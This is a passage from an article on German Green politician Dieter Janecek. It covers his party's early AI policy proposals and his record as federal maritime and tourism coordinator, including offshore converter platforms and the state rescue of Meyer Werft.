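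Janecek pursued this in the interpellation, asking how the government would make automated decisions open to review. The government said it was still examining whether new laws were necessary, and that EU data protection law already gives people a right, in principle, not to be subject to important decisions made solely by a machine. The word "solely" leaves a gap when an official or bank employee simply approves what the software suggests. The European Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as a solely automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

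The EU's AI Act of 2024 also sets stricter duties for sensitive uses, including credit scoring and access to education and public benefits. It bans some forms of social scoring (rating people by their behaviour), which the Greens had listed among the dangers that needed international rules. These similarities do not show that the Greens influenced the act, since many experts and governments were discussing similar approaches at the time.

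The Greens also suggested labelling AI-generated news, four years before ChatGPT made such text commonplace. They discussed human control only in relation to weapons, not the possibility that people could lose control of highly capable AI systems in general. Janecek's 72 questions also omit this possibility, though they cover facial recognition at a Berlin railway station and China's social credit system.

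These papers predate the rise of chatbots and the AI Act, so they are a poor guide to Janecek's current views on either. The Greens' current policy does not establish his views either. He had been out of parliament for seven months when *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen* (Lenhard, von Notz and colleagues, 2025) called for Germany to implement the AI Act faster.

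## Federal Coordinator for the Maritime Economy and Tourism

Janecek got his only federal government post in January 2023, a little over a year after the Greens entered the traffic-light coalition. He kept his Bundestag seat and became the government's main contact for shipyards, shipping companies, ports and the travel industry.

### The office and its limits

The office dates from 2000, according to BalticWind.EU, an offshore wind news site. The coordinator works at the economics ministry and deals with companies, trade unions and associations on the government's behalf.

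The cabinet appoints the coordinator. In January 2022 it filled several such posts under Robert Habeck, the Green economics minister, as his ministry announced in *Federal Government appoints commissioners and coordinators* (BMWK, 2022). Some went to parliamentary state secretaries, who are roughly junior ministers, and others to members of the Bundestag without that rank. Claudia Müller became Federal Coordinator, and Anna Christmann, who had led the Greens' AI motion in 2018, became coordinator for aerospace. Janecek later succeeded Müller, also as a member of the Bundestag without the rank of parliamentary state secretary.

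A coordinator of this kind has no vote in cabinet, and other people decide most of the questions that the industry brings to him.

| Subject | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Aid for shipyards, maritime research | Economics ministry, in some programmes together with the states |
| Seaports | Coastal states; the transport ministry writes the federal ports strategy |
| Navy ships | Defence ministry, with the Bundestag's approval for large contracts |
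| Old munitions in the sea | Environment ministry, with the coastal states |
| Tourism | Mostly the states; the economics ministry funds advertising abroad |

The Bundestag also passes the budget that pays for the economics ministry's own programmes, so a coordinator has to work largely by persuasion. He can press the industry's case with ministers and explain to the industry why it will not get what it wants.

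The coordinator's title first included tourism in January 2022, when Müller succeeded the Christian Democrat Norbert Brackmann, as marineforum's *New Federal Government Coordinator for Maritime Economy and Tourism* reported. The reason for the combination is not clear. In the previous government, Thomas Bareiß, a junior minister in the same ministry, was responsible for tourism, so someone else had to take it over when he left. The combination also suited Müller, who came from Rostock on the Baltic coast and had worked in culture and tourism. The two industries overlap in cruises, ferries and seaside resorts, but much of German tourism has nothing to do with the sea.

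### A coordinator from Munich

Müller moved to the agriculture ministry on 1 January 2023, and the cabinet confirmed Janecek as her successor on 18 January. The economics ministry recommended him for his work on industrial policy, energy and resource efficiency, and mobility, according to marineforum's *Dieter Janecek appointed new Federal Government Coordinator for Maritime Economy and Tourism* (2023). None of these subjects was specifically maritime, and his constituency was among the furthest in Germany from the coast.

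The tourism trade press noticed this too. hospitalityInside's *Who actually represents tourism in Germany?* opened by asking whether its readers knew Janecek. It complained that seven of the 16 contributions it found on his website since he took office were about the maritime economy, even though he represented Munich. This is weak evidence of neglect, because the other nine were on different subjects and the count does not measure his work in the ministry. The article also called maritime affairs his "sideline", although they come first in his title. Still, the article suggests that he had not made himself well known in the travel industry.

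His distance from the sea mattered less for industrial policy because many companies that supply shipyards are also inland. One of the world's largest makers of ship engines, now called Everllence, has its headquarters in Augsburg, near Munich. Early on, Janecek toured the port of Rostock with the state's economics minister, Reinhard Meyer, and they discussed a deeper shipping channel and the work that offshore wind could bring to local companies (Transport Journal, 2023).

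### His programme and the Bremen conference

In a 2023 interview with marineforum, *Growth through climate neutrality*, Janecek said that he wanted to build on his predecessors' programmes and improve them where appropriate. The ministry would expand its maritime research programme and group its support for climate-neutral technology under a new heading, "Climate-neutral ship". The federal and state governments also had €37 million available in 2023 to help shipyards put new products and production methods to their first industrial use.

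The programme was modest for an industry in which one cruise ship can cost more than a billion euros. It was also largely the ministry's, so it is hard to tell which parts Janecek initiated.

Janecek disagreed with the industry over naval contracts. German naval shipyards wanted the government to reserve navy orders for them, particularly after a Dutch company won the contract for the F126 frigates. The government had since classified surface warships as a key national technology, and an interviewer asked whether only German yards would now build the next frigates. Janecek replied that the classification did not guarantee this, because European law required competition. The government could make exceptions only where essential security interests demanded it, and had to give reasons for each contract. He added that German yards in Wolgast, Kiel and Hamburg were building the F126 frigates as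 subcontractors.

That described the law fairly but answered only part of the complaint. A subcontractor gets work and wages from a project, while the main contractor controls the design and gains the experience needed to win the next order. The F126 programme later fell years behind schedule, partly because of problems at the Dutch contractor.

Janecek could cite a federal programme for a pilot plant to recover and destroy old munitions in the North Sea and Baltic, but he did not promise permanent funding. The federal government would first have to negotiate a fair division of the cost with the coastal states.

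The main event of his first year was the National Maritime Conference in Bremen on 14 and 15 September 2023. The federal government holds the conference every few years with companies, trade unions and the coastal states, and the coordinator's office prepares it. Janecek had called it "an important milestone" for climate-neutral shipping and offshore wind. The conference cannot pass laws or spend money, so its effect depends on what ministers do afterwards.

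The coastal states had long wanted the federal government to contribute far more to their seaports than the €38 million a year it provides. The cabinet adopted the transport ministry's National Ports Strategy in March 2024 without committing to a larger sum. Janecek was not responsible for that decision, but it disappointed people whose interests he was supposed to represent in Berlin.

### Converter platforms for offshore wind

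Janecek's part is easier to trace in the attempt to bring converter platform construction back to Germany. Wind turbines produce alternating current, which long undersea cables carry poorly. A platform near the wind farms converts it to direct current, and a station on land converts it back for the grid. The newest platforms handle two gigawatts and weigh around 20,000 tonnes.

In September 2023, Germany had 8.3 gigawatts of offshore wind capacity and aimed to reach 30 by 2030 and 70 by 2045. Bringing all the additional power to shore through two-gigawatt platforms would require about 31 of them by 2045. The actual number will differ because wind farms close to the coast can operate without a platform, but orders on this scale could provide work for several shipyards for decades.

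In his first statement as coordinator, Janecek said that Germany needed the maritime industry to build up production capacity for offshore wind. The shipyard in Rostock-Warnemünde, which had built converter platforms in the 2010s, was an obvious site, but its last private owner had gone bankrupt, and the armed forces bought it in 2022 to repair navy ships.

In September 2023, Defence Minister Boris Pistorius agreed to let companies build platforms on the southern part of the site. Stiftung Offshore-Windenergie (2023), a foundation that promotes offshore wind, wrote that the defence ministry had hesitated for a long time and that Habeck had hinted at the decision a few days earlier. Janecek had publicly supported this kind of work and visited Rostock that year, so he may well have helped to persuade the ministry.

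The shipyards began to respond. Neptun Werft in Rostock planned a joint venture with the Belgian company Smulders to develop and build two-gigawatt platforms in Warnemünde, starting with up to 100 jobs, according to Hansa's *Neptun Werft wants to build offshore platforms with Smulders*. Its sister company Meyer Werft started work on four platforms for the grid operator Amprion in July 2024. Amprion's offshore manager, Peter Barth, thought Europe would need at least 150 platforms. Janecek said the new market was so large that nobody needed to fear losing anything, according to WFW's *Offshore im Aufwind* (2025), which also quotes Barth.

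That was too optimistic, because strong demand does not guarantee orders for German yards. They have to compete with foreign yards that already have the halls, cranes and experienced workers, and finance a platform for years before they deliver it. In July 2024 the shipbuilders called for urgent investment to support platform construction at German yards, according to SWZ|Maritime's *German shipbuilding sector optimistic but vulnerable* (2024). But their spokesman, Fassmer, said that most yards were busy and that politicians had recognised the industry's strategic importance. Two months earlier their association, VSM (2024), had complained in its annual report of a lack of political countermeasures, but it also saw politicians in Berlin and Brussels slowly recognising the dangers of depending on others.

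The traffic-light coalition did not settle the question of financing. Its successor, a coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD, promised targeted support for German yards that build converter platforms (Taylor Wessing, 2025), which suggests that the existing support was not enough.

The grid operator 50Hertz has since chosen Neptun to build key parts of an offshore converter platform in Rostock, in contracts that could total around €2.5 billion and create more than 500 jobs, according to BalticWind.EU's *Rostock to build offshore converter platform in EUR 2.5 billion boost*. This is the clearest success in any field that Janecek promoted as coordinator. The work probably would not have come to Warnemünde without the September 2023 decision.

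### The rescue of Meyer Werft

The most expensive maritime decision of Janecek's time in office was the rescue of Meyer Werft, which builds cruise ships in Papenburg, Lower Saxony. His own part in it is unclear. Chancellor Olaf Scholz promised federal support in person at the shipyard on 22 August 2024, calling it one of the "crown jewels" of industry, according to Bundesregierung's *The Meyer Werft shipyard* (2024). The budget committees in Berlin and Hanover then approved the money.

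Meyer Werft had plenty of orders, but cruise lines pay much of a ship's price only on delivery, so the shipyard has to borrow heavily while it builds. The pandemic halted the cruise market, and then energy and materials became much more expensive. By September 2024 the company was almost €2.8 billion short, according to Marine Link's *German Parliament Greenlights Rescue Plan for Shipbuilder Meyer Werft* (2024).

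The state government of Lower Saxony later explained the rescue in answers to questions from the AfD, recorded in the Niedersächsischer Landtag's *Gesamtkomplex Meyer Werft* (2026). It said that more than 20,000 jobs at the shipyard and its suppliers were in danger and that private lenders would no longer support the company. The federal and state governments shared the burden equally.

| | Federal government | Lower Saxony | Together |
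|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in the company | 40.36% | 40.36% | 80.72% |
| New equity | €200 million | €200 million | €400 million |
| Loan guarantees | about €1 billion | about €1 billion | about €2 billion |

The figures for the guarantees come from Meyer Werft (2024). They are consistent with Hansa's *Meyer Werft receives long-awaited state aid*, which reported that the two governments would guarantee 80% of a €2.6 billion credit line, or €2.08 billion. The guarantees cost nothing unless the company fails to repay its loans, but they made up most of the risk taxpayers took on. The Meyer family kept just under 20% of the company.

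EU law restricts state aid to companies, but a government may invest on terms that a private investor would also accept. Lower Saxony hired the accounting firm Deloitte in July 2024 to help check whether its investment met this condition. The state had stepped in because private finance was not available, which made the argument somewhat awkward but not contradictory. An investment can be worth making on paper even when no private investor is both able and willing to make it.

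The European Commission cleared the purchase under competition law in early December, a month after the collapse of the coalition that had agreed to it, and the two governments completed it on 19 December 2024, according to Meyer Werft (2025).

The rescue also mattered for converter platforms, an issue on which Janecek had been more visible. Neptun Werft belongs to the same group as Meyer Werft, so a bankruptcy in Papenburg would have endangered the plans for Rostock.

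### After the handover

When Christoph Ploß succeeded Janecek at the end of May 2025, the offshore wind foundation welcomed his knowledge of the wind industry and the ports, credentials Janecek did not have when he started.

Ploß took over while Meyer Werft was still losing money. The company lost almost €384 million in 2025, which ntv's *Meyer Werft macht fast 384 Millionen Euro Verlust* (2026) attributes to unprofitable old orders. That is nearly as much as the two governments had invested in equity. But revenue rose strongly and the restructuring is working, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Millionenverlust bei der Meyer Werft*. In July 2026, a month before the company published the loss, Lower Saxony said it did not expect Meyer Werft to need more capital before the restructuring ends in late 2028. If the investment failed completely, the state would lose up to €200 million in equity,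 according to part two of the Niedersächsischer Landtag's *Gesamtkomplex Meyer Werft* (2026). The state kept the details of its guarantees confidential.

The company's future now depends heavily on MSC, a shipping group based in Geneva. In December 2025 MSC's cruise line agreed to order ships worth €10 billion, which would keep the shipyard busy until 2033. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Bund will mit Milliarden für Meyer-Werft-Großauftrag bürgen* reported in July 2026 that the federal government plans to support this order with billions of euros in further guarantees. The state may therefore take on a good deal of new risk without investing new equity.

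MSC may also buy the shipyard. In September 2026 the metalworkers' union IG Metall doubted that the governments would fully return the company to private owners, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wann zieht sich der Staat aus der Meyer Werft zurück?*. Two months later the governments were close to giving MSC the right to buy their stake of about 80%, according to a *Spiegel* report that Reuters summarised in gCaptain's *MSC Nears Deal To Buy Majority Stake In German Shipyard Meyer Werft* (2026). The Meyer family was working with MSC on a form of joint ownership that would increase the family's share.

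*Spiegel* expected the parties to sign on 17 November, but officials disputed that date, according to *Meyer Werft und MSC* on the cruise website etwas MEERzeit. It is unclear whether they have signed since, or what MSC would pay. Without a price, nobody outside the talks can tell whether taxpayers would get their €400 million back. A sale would give the shipyard an owner with a strong interest in keeping it open, but other cruise lines might hesitate to order ships from a competitor.
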